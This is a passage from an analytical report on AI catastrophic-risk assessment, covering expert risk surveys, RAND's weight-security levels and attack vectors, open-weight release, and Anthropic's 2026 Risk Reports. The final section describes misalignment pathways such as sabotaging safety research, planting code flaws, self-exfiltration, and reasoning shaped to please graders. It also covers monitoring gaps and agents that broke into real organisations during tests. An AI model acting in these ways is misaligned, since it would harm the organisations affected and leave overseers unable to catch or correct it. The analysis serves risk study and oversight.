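The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
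| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The average severities are almost the same, so the order of the five means little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, though most of their ranges overlap.

Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. The other two are environmental harm (12%), which had the fewest raters, and inequality and unemployment (11%).

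Experts rated every risk as less severe on average with mitigations, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell much further for some risks than for others. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, that work on those risks may already be under way, or that higher estimates may have more room to fall. The last reason can't fully explain the differences, because the estimate for power centralization started higher than the one for competitive dynamics but fell less. Some experts may believe it is easier to slow a race than to break up concentrated power. One expert suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it.

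The panel also rated who is most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. It considered users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Tarn's fictional chief executive had a similar responsibility when she had to accept a risk on behalf of hospital patients.

### Agreement in the middle, disagreement at the top

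The experts' average ratings cluster around "substantial", but their views on catastrophe differ sharply. The confidence intervals don't show this disagreement because they describe uncertainty about the panel's average. If half the panel gave a catastrophe a 3% chance and the other half 40%, the average would be 21.5%, which doesn't match any expert's estimate.

Experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as power centralization and AI that pursues its own goals, than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime. Some experts commenting on AI that pursues its own goals wrote that models had already shown they could deceive people, while others denied that current systems have goals at all. More rounds would probably not settle that argument, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

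AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, fits the scale worst. None of the ten areas of harm covers it, and the experts interpreted the question in different ways. One was more than 99.999% sure there was no risk, but thought the remaining possibility could involve far more suffering than all factory farming. The researchers therefore leave AI welfare out of their charts. They should also have left it out of their claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

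### What other frameworks and laws call severe

Other authors set very different thresholds for the worst harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, counts an outcome as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it also deals with lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention.

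Harvard's Belfer Center uses a much lower threshold in a 2026 study of how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, defines such an attack in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He says certain frontier AI laws use some of the same thresholds to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk". Casper also co-wrote the Delphi study.

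The last column of the table divides the financial threshold by the number of casualties, to show how each source weighs money against lives.

| Source and label | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center and, according to Casper, certain frontier AI laws: major attack or critical incident | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
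| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| CARMA: extreme (level 5 of 6) | 3.5 million dead | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophic (level 5 of 5) | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher than OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" in deaths, but lower in financial losses. Its financial threshold is so low relative to its threshold for deaths that many experts may have reached the top level by considering financial losses. The 10% figures therefore can't be read as a 10% chance of a million deaths.

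Tarn assessed an attack on a region's hospitals with €100 million to €2 billion in damage. It would be "severe" in the Delphi study, level 4 of 5. The EBIOS team gave it the top level, while on the CARMA scale it falls in the bottom two of six levels. If the attack killed 60 patients, it would exceed the Belfer Center's threshold for deaths but fall far short of OpenAI's. A developer that reports only "severe" therefore tells a regulator very little, and should also give the figures.

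OpenAI's threshold may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) had called that framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The May document also includes "severe harm" in its definition of systemic risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company was still using the Preparedness Framework when it judged that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

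### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The Belfer Center's definition describes a single incident, but the Delphi study covers harm over five years, during which ordinary losses can add up. Experts commenting on cyberattacks and fraud put the threshold for catastrophe at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the period. One wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed that rate, which would mean a catastrophe is already happening without any single disaster.

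Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the top level, even if society as a whole became richer. That is a serious loss for the engineers, but it isn't comparable to a pandemic.

This weakens one of the study's main arguments. Saeri and colleagues argue that many established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and cite US dam safety guidelines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, makes the same argument and concludes that significantly more action is needed. The comparison is convincing for an event that kills a million people, but much less so for $100 billion in gradual losses, some of which may be offset by gains elsewhere. A follow-up study could ask experts for separate probabilities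 for deaths and financial losses, which would show how much of the 10% concerns deaths.

Like the other scales, this one has no upper limit, and one expert suggested adding a level above "catastrophic".

### Risks that overlap

Suppose a developer racing its rivals releases a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. That event could fall into four risk categories: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and governance failure. Saeri and colleagues separate the first two by asking whether the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but concede that the categories overlap in practice.

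It would therefore be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were separate dangers. If each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85.$$

If all the experts had the same few disasters in mind, the combined chance could be close to 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts about it, and they warn readers not to infer it.

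### Experts who aren't forecasters

The panellists know a lot about AI risk, but they have no record of predicting catastrophes accurately. Saeri and colleagues admit that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts who volunteered for the survey may also be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues, and each rated only the subjects they knew, which may be the ones that worry them most.

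The researchers chose specialists because a general forecaster may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They say the panel's estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since a factor of ten is the difference between 10% and 1%. Forecasters in tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were estimating the chance of an event that kills about 800 million people, so their forecasts don't show that the panel is wrong.

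Even a 1% chance of a million deaths within five years would justify expensive safeguards, so the case for doing more can hold even if the estimates are far off. An error that large would make the ranking of the risks unreliable, so a regulator shouldn't put weapons ahead of power centralization based on a three-point difference.

The ratings also date from late 2025, before agents from several companies broke into outside systems in 2026, as Harvard Gazette describes. Some experts might now give higher figures, especially for cyberattacks.

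### One figure for misuse and none for theft

The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is its most direct estimate for the misuse of AI. But the category includes both a state that builds autonomous weapons and an individual who misuses an ordinary chatbot. A developer can limit chatbot misuse by improving its filters, but can perhaps do very little about a state's weapons. Saeri and colleagues explain that narrower categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable. The figure is a reason for Tarn to investigate misuse, but it doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from Tarn's own model.

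Weight theft isn't one of the 24 risks. It would fit best under security vulnerabilities in AI systems, a category that also covers data leaks and attacks that make a system behave unsafely. The harm that follows a theft would probably fall under weapons and cyberattacks or under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues mention protecting the weights as a safeguard that could reduce many risks, but they didn't ask the experts how likely a theft is or how much worse it would make the other risks.

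## Theft and open release of model weights

The Delphi panel didn't estimate the risk of weight theft. RAND, whose scale of attackers SaferAI borrowed, has studied in detail who could steal the weights and how to stop them, but not how much harm would follow. Some evidence on harm comes from models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone who downloads such a model can do most of what a thief could do with it.

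### What a thief can do with a copy

A stolen copy of a model's weights is closer to a finished product than a stolen engine design, which the thief would still need a factory to build. The thief can run the model without filters, alter it and copy it again. The developer can't recall the stolen copy, whereas a company can change its passwords if someone steals them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

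RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its sources describe a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. In 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic closed it on the day it found out. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied them, closing the route would have prevented further theft, but the contractors would still have had their copies.

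The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a developer is more likely to notice or block a copy than to stop an engineer from remembering a good idea. Most people who work with the model also don't need to read the full weights, so the developer can give them software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy.

### Five categories of attacker and 38 ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. With their help, it defined the five categories of attacker that SaferAI later used, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). Attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can.

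RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. These include software flaws, stolen credentials, suppliers, physical access to buildings, and employees who take bribes or give in to threats. RAND looked for a real attack using each vector and found one for the vast majority.

The experts rated how feasible each attack vector is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's drafts and discussed the scores at workshops. The final scores are rough averages, although RAND ignored expert opinions that an attack was infeasible when an attacker in that category had already carried it out. For example, according to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most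 capable state has more than an 80% chance.

Each of these scores describes a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so an 80% score doesn't mean an 80% chance of losing the weights. The score also reflects the most capable attacker in the category and whether that attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying.

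The experts mostly agreed about the three lower categories but much less about the two that cover states. Evidence on states is poor because they keep their methods secret and many of their attacks never become public. RAND warns that this may make its scores too low. It also found eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for everyone below OC4, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against them.

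### Five security levels

For each category of attacker, RAND describes a security level that should stop it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also put in place everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
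| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't pick a particular target | Industry best practice throughout, all copies of the weights on monitored servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Strict limits on access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
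| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks except for production use, constant supervision of anyone with access, eight independent layers |

RAND says that security levels SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but that a company at SL5, the top level, could only plausibly claim to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

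A company is only as secure as its weakest point, so excellent protection against hackers doesn't make up for an employee who takes bribes or a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. This makes the security levels hard to reach for a company like Tarn, the fictional developer, which keeps a copy on every server cluster that serves customers.

The experts disagreed about what the upper levels should include. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder OC5. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. So RAND's advice is least certain on how to defend against the attackers who would probably gain most from a frontier model.

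RAND intended the levels as guidelines, not as rules that companies must prove they follow. In a later report on how such rules work in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, RAND identifies four things that a working system needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. The 2024 levels provide only a draft of the security requirements.

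In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to cover research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing levels for weights, adds five parallel levels for know-how, and lists 44 ways of stealing it. Know-how is harder to protect because it can leak in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop them, so a thief may get help in training the next model as well as a copy of the current one.

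### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale. Reuters relayed the story but couldn't verify the rating, and Daily Sabah carried the Reuters version. There is no official system for awarding RAND's levels, so outsiders have little to check the rating against.

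Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers that far too low to stop a country such as China, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

In the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the companies don't dispute the rating. Anthropic said that more investment was needed against advanced state-backed attackers, and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In August, according to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic's risk report had already described the company's security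 as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. The exact rating is uncertain, but there is little reason to doubt that a determined state could breach the companies' security.

The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 matters more than it seems, because RAND adds protection against insiders at level 3. In Tarn's EBIOS study, the attackers who might steal the weights were a state service and an insider. A company just below level 3 can't count on stopping either.

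Rosen said companies would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, which could slow development. A company that does this alone may fall behind a careless competitor, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should be required to do more. A requirement seems better than another voluntary promise because it would slow all developers in a country at once, though it wouldn't affect competitors abroad. A government that imposed one would also have to share what it knows about foreign hackers, as Rosen and others have asked.

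### Weights that are public by choice

Some developers let anyone download their weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such a release as one-directional, because a developer can release closed weights later but can't withdraw them after that. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework together. Z.AI publishes models itself, so it has an interest in rules that permit publication, but the framework's discussion of the risks is fairly frank.

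After releasing a model's weights, the developer can't see who uses the model or what for. A malicious user can remove the model's safeguards and pass the altered version to thousands of others. A company that retrains the model on harmless data may also weaken its safeguards by accident. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix helps only those who install it.

Open release also has large benefits that theft doesn't have if the thief keeps the copy secret. Outside researchers can check the developer's claims, and a hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Security teams can adapt the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

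Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. This is true of attackers who run the model themselves, but one capable group could run an altered copy and sell access to people who lack the computing power and skill to do so.

Open release is also an imperfect guide to the risks of theft. Before releasing an open model, the developer can test it on the assumption that attackers will have it, and everyone knows when it comes out. After a theft, potential victims may not know that anyone has the model. But a state that steals a model might never share its copy, in which case far fewer people could misuse it than if the developer had published it.

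### Describing the attacker before testing the model

A developer that plans to publish a model has to test it beforehand. Many tests measure whether the model would help "a malicious actor" without specifying how skilled or wealthy that person is. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers write a profile of the attacker before the test starts. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plan before a trial, which stops them from choosing a convenient method after seeing the results. The proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

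The table applies the profile's six attributes to the criminal group that Tarn fears will attack hospitals. The details and testing suggestions are illustrative.

| Attribute | Tarn's criminal group | What Tarn's testers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can adapt existing tools but not invent new ones | Recruit people with similar skills |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows little about hospital systems | Leave out anyone who has worked on them |
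| Organisational capacity | Five people who divide up the work | Test a team as well as individuals |
| Operational infrastructure | A few rented servers | Allow several agents to run at once |
| Financial capacity | €50,000 | Spend up to that amount on retraining and running the model |
| Time horizon | Six months | Run a longer test, or allow for what more time would add |

Each attribute has several tiers, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biological security and cybersecurity, or on observable facts where there is little research. Two developers who use the same tiers can compare their results, which is hard if one tested "novices" and the other "low-skilled actors".

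The budget for retraining matters particularly for an open model. If Tarn tests only the version it plans to publish, and that version refuses to help, Tarn learns very little about what a criminal could do with it a month later, after retraining it. The same problem arises if a model is stolen.

RAND combines money, skill, staff and existing access into a single scale. This works well for choosing defences, because a company can aim for a level and buy what that level requires. It works less well for describing a virologist with rare knowledge and no money, who doesn't fit any one level. Zhang's six attributes can describe her exactly, but with four tiers per attribute there would be $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attacker profiles. A developer can test only a handful, and could choose the ones its model is likely to pass.

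The attributes also describe what an attacker can do, but not how motivated they are or how many such attackers exist. An EBIOS team would rate motivation as well. So a profile makes a test result easier to interpret but doesn't give the likelihood of an attack. A developer also can't be sure that it has thought of the right profile. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

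### Environment, threat source and capability

Zhang concentrates on the attacker, but the damage an attacker does with a given model can also depend on where the model runs. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) accounts for this with E-T-C analysis, which considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. Assessors describe how a particular combination of the three could lead to harm.

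They use these scenarios to set two kinds of limit. A "red line" marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a "yellow line" is an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release and monitor it as usual. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and in the red zone the developer should suspend development or deployment.

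In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and placed none in the red zone, but it couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas with tests of 13 newer models, seven of which had public weights. The models failed hacking puzzles that required long-term planning, though later models have probably improved on this result.

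The zones depend heavily on test results, so they mostly reflect capability. The environment matters just as much for theft and open release, as the next table shows for a single model at Tarn. The last row is societal resilience, a fourth dimension that Tse and colleagues add for open models, which concerns how well the rest of society can cope. The entries are illustrative.

| Dimension | Tarn's own service | Stolen copy | Open release |
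|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Filters, logs and accounts that Tarn can close | The thief's computers, with no outside controls | Anyone's computers, with whatever controls they choose |
| Threat source | Customers, some of whom Tarn can identify | The thief, and anyone who gets a copy from the thief | Anyone who can run the model or pay someone who can |
| Enabling capability | What the model does with its safeguards on | What it does after retraining | The same, plus improvements that users share |
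| Societal resilience | Tarn can warn victims and help them | Victims may not know about the theft | Defenders know about the model and can use it too |

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter triggers for open models. A closed model can be somewhat more capable before it raises concern, because its safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. Under the EU Code, Tarn's second tier for cyber offence begins where a model completes a simulated attack in half of all runs. If Tarn planned to publish the weights, it might start that tier at a quarter of runs.

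The same reasoning ought to apply to a closed model with weak security. If Tarn can't keep out a state service, it should assess the model partly as if that service already had it. Tarn need not treat every closed model as public, since a state is less likely than an extortion gang to attack hospitals for ransom. But it shouldn't count its filters as protection against someone who can take the model without them.

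### How much of the risk of theft is structured

Assessors only partly understand the likelihood of theft, and they also lack an estimate of its severity. With RAND's framework, a developer can decide which attackers to plan for, look for gaps and fix them. None of the other methods gives such detailed help with misuse, where the attacker may be an ordinary customer.

But a good list of attackers and routes isn't a probability. To estimate the chance of losing its weights in a year, Tarn would need to know how many serious attempts to expect and how often one would get past its actual defences. RAND's scores supply neither number. Suppose Tarn expects three state operations a year, each with an independent 20% chance of reaching the weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is

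$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 \approx 0.49.$$

If there were one operation with a 10% chance of success, the probability of theft would be 10%. Nobody outside an intelligence agency could say with much confidence which assumption is better. Finding no past thefts wouldn't resolve the question either, because a skilled thief may leave no trace that Tarn can find.

The scores are also from mid-2024. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, and AI models have since become much better at cyberattacks. A criminal group with a good model may now be able to carry out some attacks that the experts thought only a state could. If so, a company that meets every SL3 requirement may no longer have the protection that SL3 is supposed to provide.

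Work on the severity of a theft is far less developed. RAND's study doesn't cover planning for the harm after a theft, and RAND notes that the security levels don't establish how secure a company needs to be. That depends on how bad a theft would be. SL3 may be enough if the worst outcome is a lost commercial lead, but even SL4 may be too low if the worst outcome is an epidemic.

A thief's computing power limits how many agents they can run at once, which puts one limit on the harm. But it doesn't limit the damage a single agent might help cause, and the thief can sell a copy of the weights to someone with more chips.

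### Counting only what the thief gains

One answer to this is to stop trying to measure all the harm that a stolen model could do. A criminal can already download a capable model for nothing, so the theft is responsible only for the difference between the two models. Researchers call this difference the *marginal risk*. If $p_s$ is a group's chance of success with the stolen model, $p_b$ its chance with the best public model and $D$ the damage from a successful attack, the theft adds an expected loss of

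$$(p_s - p_b) \times D.$$

Suppose the chance of an attack that would cause €1 billion of damage is 9% with Tarn's model and 6% with a public one. The expected loss is €90 million with Tarn's model and €60 million with the public one, so the theft adds €30 million.

This is a sensible way to deal with many thefts. If a public model is just as good at every dangerous task, stealing Tarn's model adds almost no risk. RAND leaves published models out of its framework for the same reason, and the EU Code has a similar exemption from its security duties. The approach also suggests a limit on how long the thief's advantage lasts, since Zhang cites estimates that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones.

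In some fields the gap has been even smaller. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Someone who stole the closed model would have gained very little on that measure. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological risks.

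The argument fails when the stolen model is well ahead of public ones at something dangerous. Public models may trail by only a few months on average but by much more in one skill. The argument is therefore weakest for models like Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release because of its cyber capabilities. A thief would gain most from such a model, and its developer has most reason to protect it.

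Counting only marginal harm also doesn't help when the damage has no upper limit. Suppose no public model could help a group start an epidemic, but Tarn's model gives it a 1% chance. Then $p_b$ is zero and all of the expected harm is marginal. If nobody can put an upper limit on the damage $D$, nobody can put one on 1% of $D$ either. Public models will catch up within a year, but that doesn't help much because an epidemic that starts before then would continue afterward.

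Another difficulty is that each new public model raises the baseline, $p_b$, so the next release or theft seems to add little, even if the total danger has grown a great deal. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), avoids this by using a fixed baseline of what was already possible without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. If Tarn's criminals would have had a 1% chance with those tools, its model adds eight percentage points by this measure instead of three. The fixed baseline better shows how much danger AI has added overall, while the moving one is more useful for deciding how much to spend on protecting a particular model. A developer should report both, because either alone can make the same model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

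The right baseline also depends on who the thief is. A state that already has an advanced model may gain less than a comparison with public models suggests, unless the stolen weights reveal methods that help it overtake the developer. A criminal group may gain much more. Tarn would have to make a separate estimate for each kind of thief, and after a theft it may not know who has the model.

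## Anthropic's risk reports and the incidents of 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports, in which it makes a prose argument about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The second appeared on 14 August, two weeks after the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company earlier in July. These incidents let readers compare a developer's own list of risks with what its models later did.

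### Who approves a Risk Report and what depends on it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, requires the reports. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without setting a threshold in deaths or dollars. It promises a report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal model that could be significantly more dangerous.

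For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could occur, its test results and its safeguards. It then judges the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. In-house experts draft the report and other employees look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models pose little marginal risk.

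The policy requires an outside review only when a model can compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public version of the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases. The trust hadn't used this power for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

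A risk report informs Anthropic's decisions but doesn't bind them, so a bad rating wouldn't automatically cause a delay. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 commits it to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match. Anthropic's reason, which may be right, is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

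### Three threats and four ratings

The August report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. It assesses three threats and gives separate ratings for two kinds of chemical and biological weapon, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and thezvi describe.

| Threat | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | A model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it, making a later disaster more likely | Low, up from very low |
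| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that power shifts suddenly or people lose control | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known types of weapon | A model helps people with basic technical training to make one | Low |
| Novel weapons | A model helps a well-resourced group to make something far worse than Covid-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Misalignment, in the first row, is the first of Anthropic's threats and covers only tampering that could lead to very serious harm. Some of the trade press got this wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a "Threat Model 2" for smaller hazards, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* repeats this and identifies it as the category that rose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on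 the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of the misalignment threat and lists eight pathways to such harm. For example, a model might deliberately do safety research badly, plant flaws in code for its successors to exploit, copy itself out of the company or interfere with decisions in a government.

Part of the evidence on automated research comes from CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which may make later models look better by comparison. Anthropic admits it is less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, according to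 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The evidence was already in dispute in February, when Anthropic called this risk very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating.

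### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if two things are true. A reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's rules for the model, and it could affect what the model does. The company divides such misalignment into three kinds and breaks down the risk from each in the same way:

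$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of the harm not prevented}$$

It then fills in most of the terms with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, because people have seen examples | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
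| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Low for chance and harm together | (See left) | Low |

Two further risks need separate arguments: misalignment that causes harm by a route outside the eight pathways, and misalignment that somebody creates deliberately. Anthropic rates both as low.

Anthropic's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that current models are bad at hiding what they do. If they are, finding no sign of severe misalignment is fairly good evidence that there is none. In Anthropic's tests, models did poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. But the company also found that its training process had sometimes let a model's written reasoning influence its reward, which can teach a model to write what graders like. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic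 believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor. The company's main evidence is therefore weaker for these two models, which are the most important ones to assess.

The low figures in the last column rest partly on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try something harmful many times, that some attempts would occur where monitors can see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. One monitor reads the model's output and covers all the reasoning that the most common agent software produces. Another reads requests as well as outputs, but checks only 0.2% of some traffic in which models use tools. All the incidents behind the higher rating occurred in that traffic, according to ai.rud.is. If an agent takes 100 steps there and the monitor picks steps independently, the chance that it checks at least one is

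$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 0.18.$$

The first monitor may improve those odds. But as thezvi points out, Anthropic found its three breaches only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff would probably notice.

### From "very low" to "low"

In Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview rated the risk as still very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low". In August, it announced that its rating had risen from "very low" to "low".

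So Anthropic was already using the word "low" about two months before the report that announced the rise. It may have used the word loosely in the system card, or the rating may have risen in June and the August report may give only the change since February's. Readers can't tell from these documents when the company changed its assessment. The next Risk Report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

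Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but that it chose "low" as a precaution. The first claim is a little odd, because the total includes deliberately created misalignment, which is already rated "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi makes a similar point, notes that nothing strictly separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and leans towards "medium".

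The report's figures for novel weapons give some idea of what "low" can cover. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to make such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives

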